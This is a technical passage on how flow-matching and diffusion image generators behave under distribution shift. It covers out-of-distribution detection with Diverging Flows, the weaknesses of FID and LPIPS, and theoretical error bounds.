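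A generative classifier is more robust when the correct answer is one of the known classes, but it has no "none of these" option. Given a picture of a bicycle, a model trained on two types of bird will still label it as one of the two birds. To reject the picture, it would need an absolute threshold on likelihood, and the problem with simple images would return.

### Why an unfamiliar condition may raise no alarm

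The likelihood tests above score an image given to the flow. When a flow generates an image from a condition, the software can score the output instead, but this may not reveal an unfamiliar input. For example, a flow that turns handwritten digits into photographs of house numbers may also turn a picture of a shoe into a convincing house number that has no sensible relation to the shoe.

Extrapolating without warning is especially dangerous when the output is a prediction. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret, 2026) gives the example of the weather model FourCastNet. When researchers trained it without data on the strongest tropical cyclones, it predicted mild conditions as a Category 5 cyclone approached.

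Their explanation begins with the flow's average squared velocity error under a condition c:

E(c) = E ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − u‖²

Here u is the target velocity, x₁ − x₀. Suppose that moving the condition by a small distance changes the network's velocity by at most K times that distance, and that no velocity is longer than M. For a fixed target u, they prove that

|E(c̃) − E(c)| ≤ 2K(M + ‖u‖)·‖c̃ − c‖

where c is a valid condition and c̃ an invalid one. If the network is smooth, K is small, and the error under c̃ must be close to the error under c when the two conditions are close. A large error can't serve as an alarm there because a smooth network can't produce one.

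For example, let K = 0.5 and M = ‖u‖ = 2. If the invalid condition is 0.01 away from the valid one, the error can differ by at most 0.04. If it is 4 away, the bound is 16, which is also the largest error possible with these velocities, so the bound rules nothing out. The argument therefore explains missed alarms just outside the training conditions, but not why a flow trained on digits also fails to react to a shoe, which is much further away. That depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

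Tsakonas and colleagues also say that ordinary training drives E(c) to nearly zero for valid conditions. Training generally can't do this, because averaging leaves some error (about 1.8 at the halfway mark in the one-pixel flow). Their main argument still holds, because it is about how much the error can change between neighbouring conditions.

### Training a flow to take a crooked path

Their method, Diverging Flows, uses the freedom that the loss leaves outside the training conditions. It trains the network to produce a normal velocity for valid conditions and a clearly wrong one for invalid conditions nearby. Each training step uses a valid condition c and an altered version c̃, and adds two penalties to the usual loss:

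L_repel = max( 0, ‖u − v(c)‖ − ‖u − v(c̃)‖ + m_r )

L_curve = max( 0, d(u, v(c)) − d(u, v(c̃)) + m_c )

The first penalty compares the sizes of the two errors. The second compares directions, where d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two velocities. The margins m_r and m_c set how much worse the velocity under the invalid condition has to be. For example, if m_r is 1.0 and the errors are 0.3 under the valid condition and 0.5 under the invalid one, the first penalty is 0.8. It falls to zero once the error under the invalid condition reaches 1.3, and increasing that error further does not reduce the penalty.

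The altered conditions matter because they define the boundary. The group's general-purpose method for generating them is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a valid condition and makes a few small changes in the direction that increases the velocity error fastest, without moving any input value by more than a fixed amount ε. As training makes the velocity change more sharply near the boundary, PGD finds more useful examples there.

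In use, the software can't calculate the velocity error, since nobody knows the correct final image for a new input. It measures how far the path strays from a straight line instead:

S = Σᵢ mean |x̂(tᵢ) − [ (1 − tᵢ)·x₀ + tᵢ·x̂₁ ]|

Here x̂(tᵢ) is the state after step i, x̂₁ is the finished image, and the mean is over all the image's values. In the four-step one-pixel example, the sample went from 0.600 through 0.450, 0.366 and 0.495 to 1.000. A straight path would have gone through 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The deviations are 0.250, 0.434 and 0.405, so S is about 1.09 even though the flow and the result are correct.

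Because normal paths also bend, the software needs a threshold based on valid examples. It calculates S for M valid conditions that were not used in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, this is the 95th lowest score. The software rejects any new condition with a higher score. This procedure, called *split conformal prediction*, accepts a new valid condition with at least 95% probability if the condition comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples.

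To support the path score, Tsakonas and colleagues prove that if the velocity along a path differs from its average by at least Δ in mean square, the path's total squared acceleration is at least π²Δ. But the new penalties push the velocity away from the training target u and do not directly require it to vary along the path. A flow could satisfy the first penalty with a constant but wrong velocity, which would give a straight path and an S of zero. The experiments therefore have to test whether training produces crooked paths.

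### Digits, spirals and weather maps

The image test uses flows that receive a handwritten MNIST digit and generate a colour photograph of the same digit as a house number. The unfamiliar inputs are images of clothing from FashionMNIST and handwritten Japanese characters from Kuzushiji-MNIST. The characters are the harder case because their strokes resemble those of digits.

| Flow and score | FID | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, Japanese characters |
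|---|---|---|---|
| Standard flow, likelihood | 4.102 | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| Standard flow, path deviation | 4.102 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| Diverging Flows, PGD | 4.104 | 0.955 | 0.860 |
| Diverging Flows, distorted digits | 4.109 | 0.987 | 0.892 |

The standard flow's scores are close to chance. Measuring path deviation helped only after the training changed, so the gain comes from the new loss. FID hardly changed, which suggests that the generated house numbers were as convincing as before, but FID doesn't measure whether each one shows the requested digit.

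The difference between 0.529 and 0.987 makes likelihood look weaker than it needs to be, because this test uses the likelihood of the generated house number, while the unfamiliar input is the condition. A separate flow trained on the digits themselves might do much better. In Josias and Brink's results, such a flow gave clothing 4.68 bits per dimension and digits only 1.15. However, likelihood tends to work when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training images, as clothing is compared with digits. Training a flow on clothing and testing it on digits would be a harder test.

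DiffPath, an existing detector, examines the conditions directly. It needs its own diffusion model and measures how an input moves along that model's path. Its better version scored 0.991 for clothing and 0.929 for Japanese characters, both slightly above Diverging Flows. The main advantage of Diverging Flows is therefore convenience, since it needs no second model when generating and calculating the path score adds only about 0.8% to the running time.

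The group's simplest test uses points in a plane. Valid conditions lie on a spiral, and invalid ones lie elsewhere in the surrounding square. When the task was to generate points on the spiral, the AUROC was 0.493 for the standard flow's likelihood and 0.981 for Diverging Flows. At a threshold that accepted 95% of valid conditions, the standard flow's likelihood also accepted 97.0% of the invalid ones, while Diverging Flows accepted 4.6%. When the task was to predict a point's next ten positions, Diverging Flows had an AUROC of 0.998, and the prediction error was almost unchanged.

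The third test is to predict a map of surface temperature six hours ahead. The maps are 64 by 64 pixels, and the unfamiliar inputs have an artificial hot spot in a historically cold region. The table also includes an ensemble of three standard flows, for which disagreement between their predictions is the sign that an input is unfamiliar.

| Method | Mean squared error on valid maps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
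| Standard flow, likelihood | 0.00081 | 0.512 |
| Standard flow, path deviation | 0.00081 | 0.599 |
| Ensemble of three flows | 0.00067 | 0.863 |
| Diverging Flows | 0.00082 | 0.991 |

The ensemble was clearly worse at detecting hot spots but better at forecasting. Someone with the resources to train and run three models might prefer it when accuracy on ordinary days matters most. Its warning is also less suitable for open-ended image generation, because different pictures can be good answers to the same prompt.

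At the 95% threshold, Diverging Flows accepted 1.6% of the maps with hot spots. It also separated real weather maps perfectly from random noise, digits, clothing and Japanese characters, although the altered maps used in training were all close to real ones. Tsakonas and colleagues argue that the crooked paths must spread outwards from the boundary because nothing in the training straightens distant paths, but nothing in the training keeps those paths crooked either. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence for this network, but not for every network trained in the same way.

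### What the alarm depends on

Diverging Flows needs suitable negative examples, but they don't have to be real examples of the shift that occurs in use. The table shows how the AUROC varies with the method used to create or obtain the negative examples.

| Negative examples | Weather, hot spots | Digits, clothing | Digits, Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the input masked | 0.729 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
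| Characters from other alphabets (Omniglot) | – | 0.710 | 0.572 |
| Distorted or partly erased inputs | 0.733 | 0.987 | 0.892 |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.860 |

Distorted inputs worked best for digits and poorly for weather. Even real handwriting from other alphabets prepared the flow poorly for Japanese characters. PGD is the safest choice of the four because it did well on both tasks, but it slows training and has its own settings to choose. On the weather maps, setting ε to 0.8 reduced the AUROC to 0.640, and setting the margin m_r to 10 reduced it to 0.668. A developer can't discover such a failure from valid inputs alone, so choosing the settings still requires some examples of what the flow should reject.

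PGD also treats conditions close to the training data as invalid, though some of them may be valid. A flow trained on letters at 0° and 36° might draw the letter correctly at 18°, and training it to reject everything just outside the known angles could remove this ability. The tests measured accuracy on valid inputs from the training distribution but not on unseen conditions in between, so they don't show how much of this ability would be lost.

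The conformal guarantee limits how often the software rejects valid inputs, but it doesn't limit how many invalid inputs pass. The 1.6% for hot spots comes from one test, and the figure could be very different for another kind of error. The guarantee also fails if the valid inputs change, for example when a weather service extends its forecasts to a new region.

Most of a detector's alarms can be false when invalid inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are invalid and the detector catches all of them. If its threshold is set to accept 95% of valid inputs, it may also reject about 50 of the 990 valid ones, so only one alarm in six is correct. Raising the acceptance rate to 99% would reduce the false alarms to about 10, but the detector might miss some invalid inputs.

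The threshold is also specific to the sampler, because S is a sum over steps and its values change with the number of steps. An image generator that lets users choose the number of steps would need a threshold for each setting. Detection of clothing and Japanese characters stayed almost constant, though, when Tsakonas and colleagues changed the solver or used 25 steps instead of 50. Guidance probably changes the paths too.

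The largest images in these tests were 64 by 64 pixels, and none of the flows took text prompts. Applying the method to a large text-to-image model would require deciding what counts as an invalid prompt. PGD could alter the text encoder's output, but a small change there might still correspond to a reasonable request. Many users also want pictures that were not in the training data, so an alarm that rejected unusual prompts, such as the horse-riding astronaut, would be of little use if the model could draw them.

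## Why is behaviour under shift hard to measure and to predict?

Quality scores usually compare generated images with a set of real images or one true image. Under a shift, the right images for comparison may not exist, and scores designed for ordinary photographs may respond to the wrong differences. Prediction is harder still, because a mathematical guarantee requires a measure of the shift's size, and two reasonable measures can rank the same two shifts differently.

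### FID without the right reference images

If FID used only one feature, its formula would be

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the feature in each set. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 on the training images and 3 on correct images for a new condition, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. One flow ignores the condition and returns training-like images. Another gets close to the correct images, with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation.

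| Output | FID against training images | FID against correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Training-like | 0 | 9 |
| Nearly correct | 6.25 | 0.25 |

Someone with no images of the new condition might use the training set as the reference, and would then prefer the flow whose images don't show the requested condition.

Even testers who have images of the new condition often have only a few, and FID is much higher in small samples. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two sets of real CIFAR-10 images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. A perfect generator could therefore score about 24 with 2,000 images, and FIDs from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

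FID also compares only means and covariances. The one-pixel training set has only the values −1 and +1, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, the same as for the Gaussian starting noise. If the pixel value is the only feature, raw noise gets a perfect FID of 0. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a common alternative, would also be 0, because it compares averages of products of up to three feature values, and these match too.

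Chen produced the same effect with pictures by starting from noise and optimising 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while real photographs outside the reference set scored 58.6. An ordinary generator is very unlikely to produce such images by accident, so the experiment is little evidence of how often FID fails in practice.

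FID also doesn't distinguish too little variety from too much, since swapping the two sets of images leaves it unchanged. Chen's score, ZID, adds a sign to tell these cases apart. The sign correctly indicated a loss of variety in the ImageNet generator SiT-XL under strong guidance. ZID still needs a reference set, so it doesn't help with a condition that has none.

The choice of reference set can even reverse a trend in FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 sampling steps. More steps generally improved ImageReward, an automatic score that stands in for human judgement. FID also improved when the reference set was either of two face datasets, but it got worse when the reference set was COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, which contain many kinds of scene.

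The degree of clustering among the reference images explained about 71% of the variation in these trends, although six datasets are too few for a precise figure. On the varied datasets, FID tracked the diversity of the generated images more closely than their individual quality. The scores still depended on the reference set when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID or used DINOv2 features. A tester who has to switch reference sets because of a shift may therefore reach a different verdict on the same model.

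### Features learned from ordinary photographs

The recognition network behind FID was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes, and those classes influence the score even on images they don't describe. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes a test in which researchers resampled generated faces so that the network's most likely classes for them matched its classes for real faces. FID fell sharply, although the pool of generated faces was the same. A version of FID using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text, hardly changed.

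FID's dependence on ImageNet classes can change which model scores better. In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023), StyleSwin made better celebrity faces than the diffusion model DDPM, but DDPM had the better FID because its faces fell into ImageNet classes in more realistic proportions. On pictures of churches, where the class proportions were more alike, StyleSwin had the better FID.

Scans and microscope images are even further from ImageNet than faces are. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality for medical AI, warns that FID's Gaussian assumption may fail for out-of-distribution content. It also mentions a study of synthetic chest X-rays that used both the usual ImageNet-trained network and one trained on X-rays. A specialised network is probably better if it has learned the features that matter, but the one used on the weak-lensing maps evidently had not.

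### Two outputs in opposite orders

When the true image is available, no reference set is needed, but PSNR and LPIPS may still rank outputs differently. For example, suppose the true image is a row of eight pixels with faint stripes, whose values alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. One method returns 0.5 for every pixel. Another returns the stripes shifted by one pixel, so every 0.4 becomes 0.6 and vice versa.

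LPIPS averages the weighted squared difference between the two images' features over all positions. Here, the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels can substitute for those features. This difference is 0.2 everywhere in the true image, 0.2 in the displaced stripes and 0 in the flat output.

| Output | Mean squared pixel error | PSNR (higher is better) | Squared feature difference (lower is better) |
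|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.01 | 20.0 | 0.04 |
| Displaced stripes | 0.04 | 14.0 | 0 |

The flat output scores better on PSNR, and the displaced stripes score better on the feature comparison. LPIPS itself uses many learned features and would not give the displaced stripes a perfect score, but it can reverse the PSNR ranking for the same reason. For a photograph of a striped shirt, most people would prefer the stripes. If the stripes were layers of tissue whose exact positions a surgeon needed, the displaced version could be more dangerous because it looks right.

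*Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) describes the same conflict in image restoration. PSNR rewards overly smooth results, while LPIPS rewards realistic texture even when some of it is a plausible hallucination. LPIPS still detects some effects of a shift. For example, LPIPS scores on walnut scans were much worse when the flow had been trained on the wrong images. LPIPS is least reliable when the invented detail has the right texture.

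Better models would not remove the conflict between low error and realistic output. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), by Blau and Michaeli, proves that no restoration method can achieve some combinations of the two. For example, suppose a measurement contains no information about a single pixel, whose true value is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Always answering 0 gives a mean squared error of 1, the lowest possible, but 0 is not a realistic value. Guessing −1 or +1 at random gives realistic values in the right proportions but raises the error to 2.

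A method that always gave the opposite of the true value would also have the right proportions, but its error would be 4. FID and KID could not detect that error because, as *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) points out, they measure only the overall distribution of the restored images. A restoration method can therefore get an excellent FID even if it gives every patient someone else's scan.

The preferred method may also depend on when sampling stops. In *DiracDiffusion* (2023), measures of pixel error improved early in the run and then got worse, while LPIPS kept improving for most of the run. Changing the stopping point could make the same model look better on either measure.

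Other perceptual measures address some of these limitations. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, whereas a newer measure, DreamSim, also captures layout, pose and content. DreamSim should therefore be better at detecting a human face in a picture of a cat. But both measures are calibrated to people's judgements of similarity, which may not match a radiologist's view of what matters in a scan.

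### A shift has no single size

To measure how quickly quality falls as shift grows, a tester has to rank shifts by size. Pixel distance is often a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In a grey scan of 256 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.02 × 256 = 5.12, although the change is barely visible. Adding a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels, each changed by 0.3, moves it only 0.3 × 10 = 3.

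Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, avoid measuring existing shifts by building shifts of known strength. They define the intensity of a shift as

I = 1 − (size of the overlap between the two supports) / (size of the new support)

A shift intensity of 0 means that the training distribution covers all the new images, and an intensity near 1 means that it covers almost none. Nobody can calculate this intensity for real photographs, so Friedman and Chowers work with the starting noise of a generator. They use EDM without added randomness, so each noise vector gives one image. They train on images from one region of the noise and test on images from another.

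They vary the second region in three ways:

- *Overlap* rotates a hemisphere of noise directions by a chosen angle.
- *Extend* enlarges the hemisphere to cover more directions.
- *Truncation* increases the length of the noise vectors.

The resulting images were used to test classifiers, not generators. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, even when the images hardly looked different. Doubling the number of training images from the same region made almost no difference, but training on the whole range of noise eliminated the drop in accuracy. The drop was roughly proportional to the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image, but the rate depended on how the classifier had been trained.

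The overlap scale rises more abruptly than the angles suggest. To produce a hemisphere, the software places each noise vector halfway between a random direction and a fixed one. The noise for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the fixed one. Nearly all the training noise therefore lies in a thin ring at 45° to the fixed direction. Rotating the fixed direction by 10° moves the ring by almost ten times the ring's standard deviation along the direction of rotation. After this rotation, the intensity is already close to 1 if we count only the region that holds 99% of the probability, although the pictures still look much alike.

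Truncation, which rescales the noise, can spoil the test images themselves. On 64 by 64 colour images from ImageNet, multiplying the noise by 1.1 produced such strong artefacts that Friedman and Chowers usually left those images out. The noise normally has a length of about 111, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the change adds about 11 to the length and puts the noise far outside the normal range for EDM.

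The same construction could rank shifts by size for a flow. A researcher could train a restoration model on images from one region of EDM's noise and test it on images from increasingly distant regions. This would show how error changes with the size of the shift, which the cell-image tests could not, but only for kinds of image that EDM can already make. It would not cover a new scanner or an object absent from EDM's training data.

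### Guarantees without a shift

Most theory about the accuracy of flows assumes that they are trained and used on the same distribution. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* bounds the Wasserstein distance between the learned distribution and the one the training images came from.

Even without a shift, error bounds for flow matching can be too loose to use. *On the Error Analysis of Triangular Transport Maps for Conditional Generation* (2026) notes that these bounds multiply the velocity error by a factor that grows exponentially with the field's steepest slope, integrated over time. In the exact one-pixel field, the slope is steepest midway between the two training images and already reaches 890 at t = 0.9. It integrates to about 4,860 between t = 0.9 and t = 0.99, which gives a factor of about e⁴⁸⁶⁰. Yet most samples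 are near a training image by then, where the field shrinks errors. A trained network is smoother, so its factor is smaller, but the bound still treats every sample as if it were where the slope is steepest.

The same paper sketches a version for conditional flows, which would average the error over conditions, but leaves developing it to later work. A low average error over familiar conditions would not limit the error under an unfamiliar one.

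### The cost of a shift in theory

*Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (Luo, Chada and colleagues, 2026) includes the shift in the guarantee. In its notation, time runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a clean image to T for almost pure noise. Sampling runs backwards from T and stops at a small positive time t₀, because the score may not exist for a clean image.

The distribution in use may differ from the training distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, computed by averaging squared distances and taking the square root. The *score risk* is the worst-case average squared error of the learned score over all shifts within this limit. The average is taken over noisy images from the new distribution and over all times from t₀ to T.

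They prove that this risk is at most the sum of two parts. One comes from having limited training data and shrinks as the number of training images grows. The part due to the shift is

2e^(−t₀)·ε² / ( (T − t₀)(1 − e^(−t₀)) )

With ε = 0.1 and T = 5, this is about 0.40 at t₀ = 0.01 and 4.0 at t₀ = 0.001. Doubling ε quadruples it. The formula doesn't include the number of training images or the number of dimensions. If the training images lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions, learning the training distribution takes much less data, but the shift part stays the same.

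A training set with a single image shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the image in use is the same one, moved by a distance ε. The score of a noisy copy points towards the image, so moving the image changes the score by e^(−t/2)·ε/(1 − e^(−t)), which grows quickly as the noise disappears. For ε = 0.1, the average square of this change is 0.20 with t₀ = 0.01 and 2.0 with t₀ = 0.001, half the upper bound in each case. Extra copies of the old image would not reduce this error, because they contain no information about where the image has moved.

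Luo and colleagues also prove that any method of estimating the score from training data alone has a worst-case error of at least a constant times ε². This lower bound applies only when t₀ is at most 1/(16π²), or about 0.0063, and ε is at most √t₀, which excludes both numerical examples above. Its constant is about 8,000 times smaller than the upper bound's. With ε = 0.03 and t₀ = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.000045 and the upper bound is 0.36. The theorem therefore establishes how the unavoidable error grows with ε, but leaves its size very uncertain.

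The worst case also assumes that nobody has any information about the shift, so the theorem doesn't rule out solutions that use such information. A hospital that knows its new scanner makes every image slightly brighter can correct the brightness, and a researcher with a few dozen images from the new distribution can fine-tune the model on them.

Luo and colleagues checked their results on a distribution of four points in three dimensions, which they moved in 12 directions. The errors stayed below the upper bounds, and the shift became the main source of error as ε grew. Moving all the points together is a simple shift, so the experiment illustrates the theorem without testing it on anything like photographs.

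The theorem covers diffusion with one noise schedule, and its exact rate doesn't apply to flow matching. On a straight path, moving the single training image by ε changes the velocity by ε/(1 − t), where t is the flow's own time. If the flow stops at the same ratio of noise to image as before, the average squared error in the velocity is about 0.11 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, a threefold increase compared with the tenfold increase in the score error. The error is still proportional to ε², but a bound for flows would have to depend on the stopping time in a different way.

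A large change in meaning can also produce a small ε. Suppose one scan in every hundred gains the 10 by 10 lesion and the others stay the same. The average squared distance is then at most 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, so ε is at most 0.3. Brightening every scan by 0.02 gives an ε of 5.12. The shift part of the bound is about 290 times as large for the brightening as for the lesions, although the lesions matter far more to the patients.

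In this theory, a well-formed image can still be an error. A diffusion model that has learned the score of its training distribution perfectly keeps producing perfect images like those in its training data, but they count as wrong because the population has changed. This happened to the furniture shop in Hanoi, whose generated kitchens had the proportions of kitchens in another country. The theory applies much less to unfamiliar prompts, where the question is how the network responds to an input it never received in training.

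### Splitting the error under an unseen condition

*Decomposing Out-of-Distribution Error in Conditional Flow Matching via Wasserstein Geometry*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses unfamiliar conditions directly. It treats generation as a map that assigns a distribution of images to each condition. It assumes a *coarse embedding*, which roughly means that nearby conditions have similar image distributions and distant conditions have different ones. Under this assumption, the paper bounds the error with three components:

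- *Interpolation sparsity* reflects how poorly the training conditions cover the region around the new one.
- *Geometric distortion* reflects a mismatch between distances in the model's representation of the conditions and distances between the correct images.
- *In-distribution fit* is the error that remains on familiar conditions.

A simpler bound with similar ingredients follows from the triangle inequality. Let c be the new condition and c′ the nearest training condition, at distance h. If the correct distribution changes by at most K per unit of distance and the generated one by at most K̂, then

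error at c ≤ error at c′ + (K + K̂)·h

Suppose a flow trains on a letter rotated in steps of 36°, so that an unseen angle is at most 18° from a training angle. Let the error on training angles be 0.1, K be 0.02 per degree and K̂ be 0.03 per degree. The error bound for unseen angles is then 0.1 + (0.02 + 0.03) × 18 = 1.0. Training in steps of 18° would reduce it to 0.55, while fitting the original angles perfectly would reduce it only to 0.9. A developer with these numbers should therefore collect more angles before training for longer.

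The ICML paper reports this kind of use on synthetic and real image datasets. The three components tracked generalisation during training and indicated different faults in different datasets, and changes aimed at one component improved results predictably. The paper describes all three as tractable, but how easy they are to estimate in practice depends on the conditions.

In-distribution fit is the easiest to measure, because a tester can compare generated images with held-out real images of familiar conditions. The result still depends on the choice of distance, and a small test set will make it noisy. Sparsity is also easy to estimate for angles or drug doses, but for digit labels the distance from a 9 to the nearest familiar digit is arbitrary. For text, a tester could measure distances between prompts with a text encoder, but would also need the training captions, which companies can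 withhold.

Distortion is the hardest to estimate. A developer can generate images under neighbouring conditions and see how fast they change, but measuring how fast the *correct* images change requires correct images for the new condition, which the user usually lacks. Estimates from familiar conditions can fail abruptly. Suppose a flow learns how a pond looks at 10, 15 and 20 °C. The water hardly changes between those temperatures, so the estimate of K is small, but that estimate fails at −10 °C because the pond has frozen.

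Researchers building a benchmark can avoid this difficulty by holding back conditions for which they already have the images. They can then check whether the three components explain the error. A user with a new condition can't make that check and has to assume that it behaves like the old ones.

Both theories bound how far the outputs can be from the correct distribution, but neither predicts which wrong image will appear. If the bound is 1.0 at 18°, the flow might draw the letter cleanly at 12°, blend the two familiar angles into a blur, or draw a sharp letter with a stroke missing. All three could be the same distance from the correct image. A user might not mind the slightly wrong angle and would notice the blur, but could easily mistake the letter with the missing stroke for a different letter.
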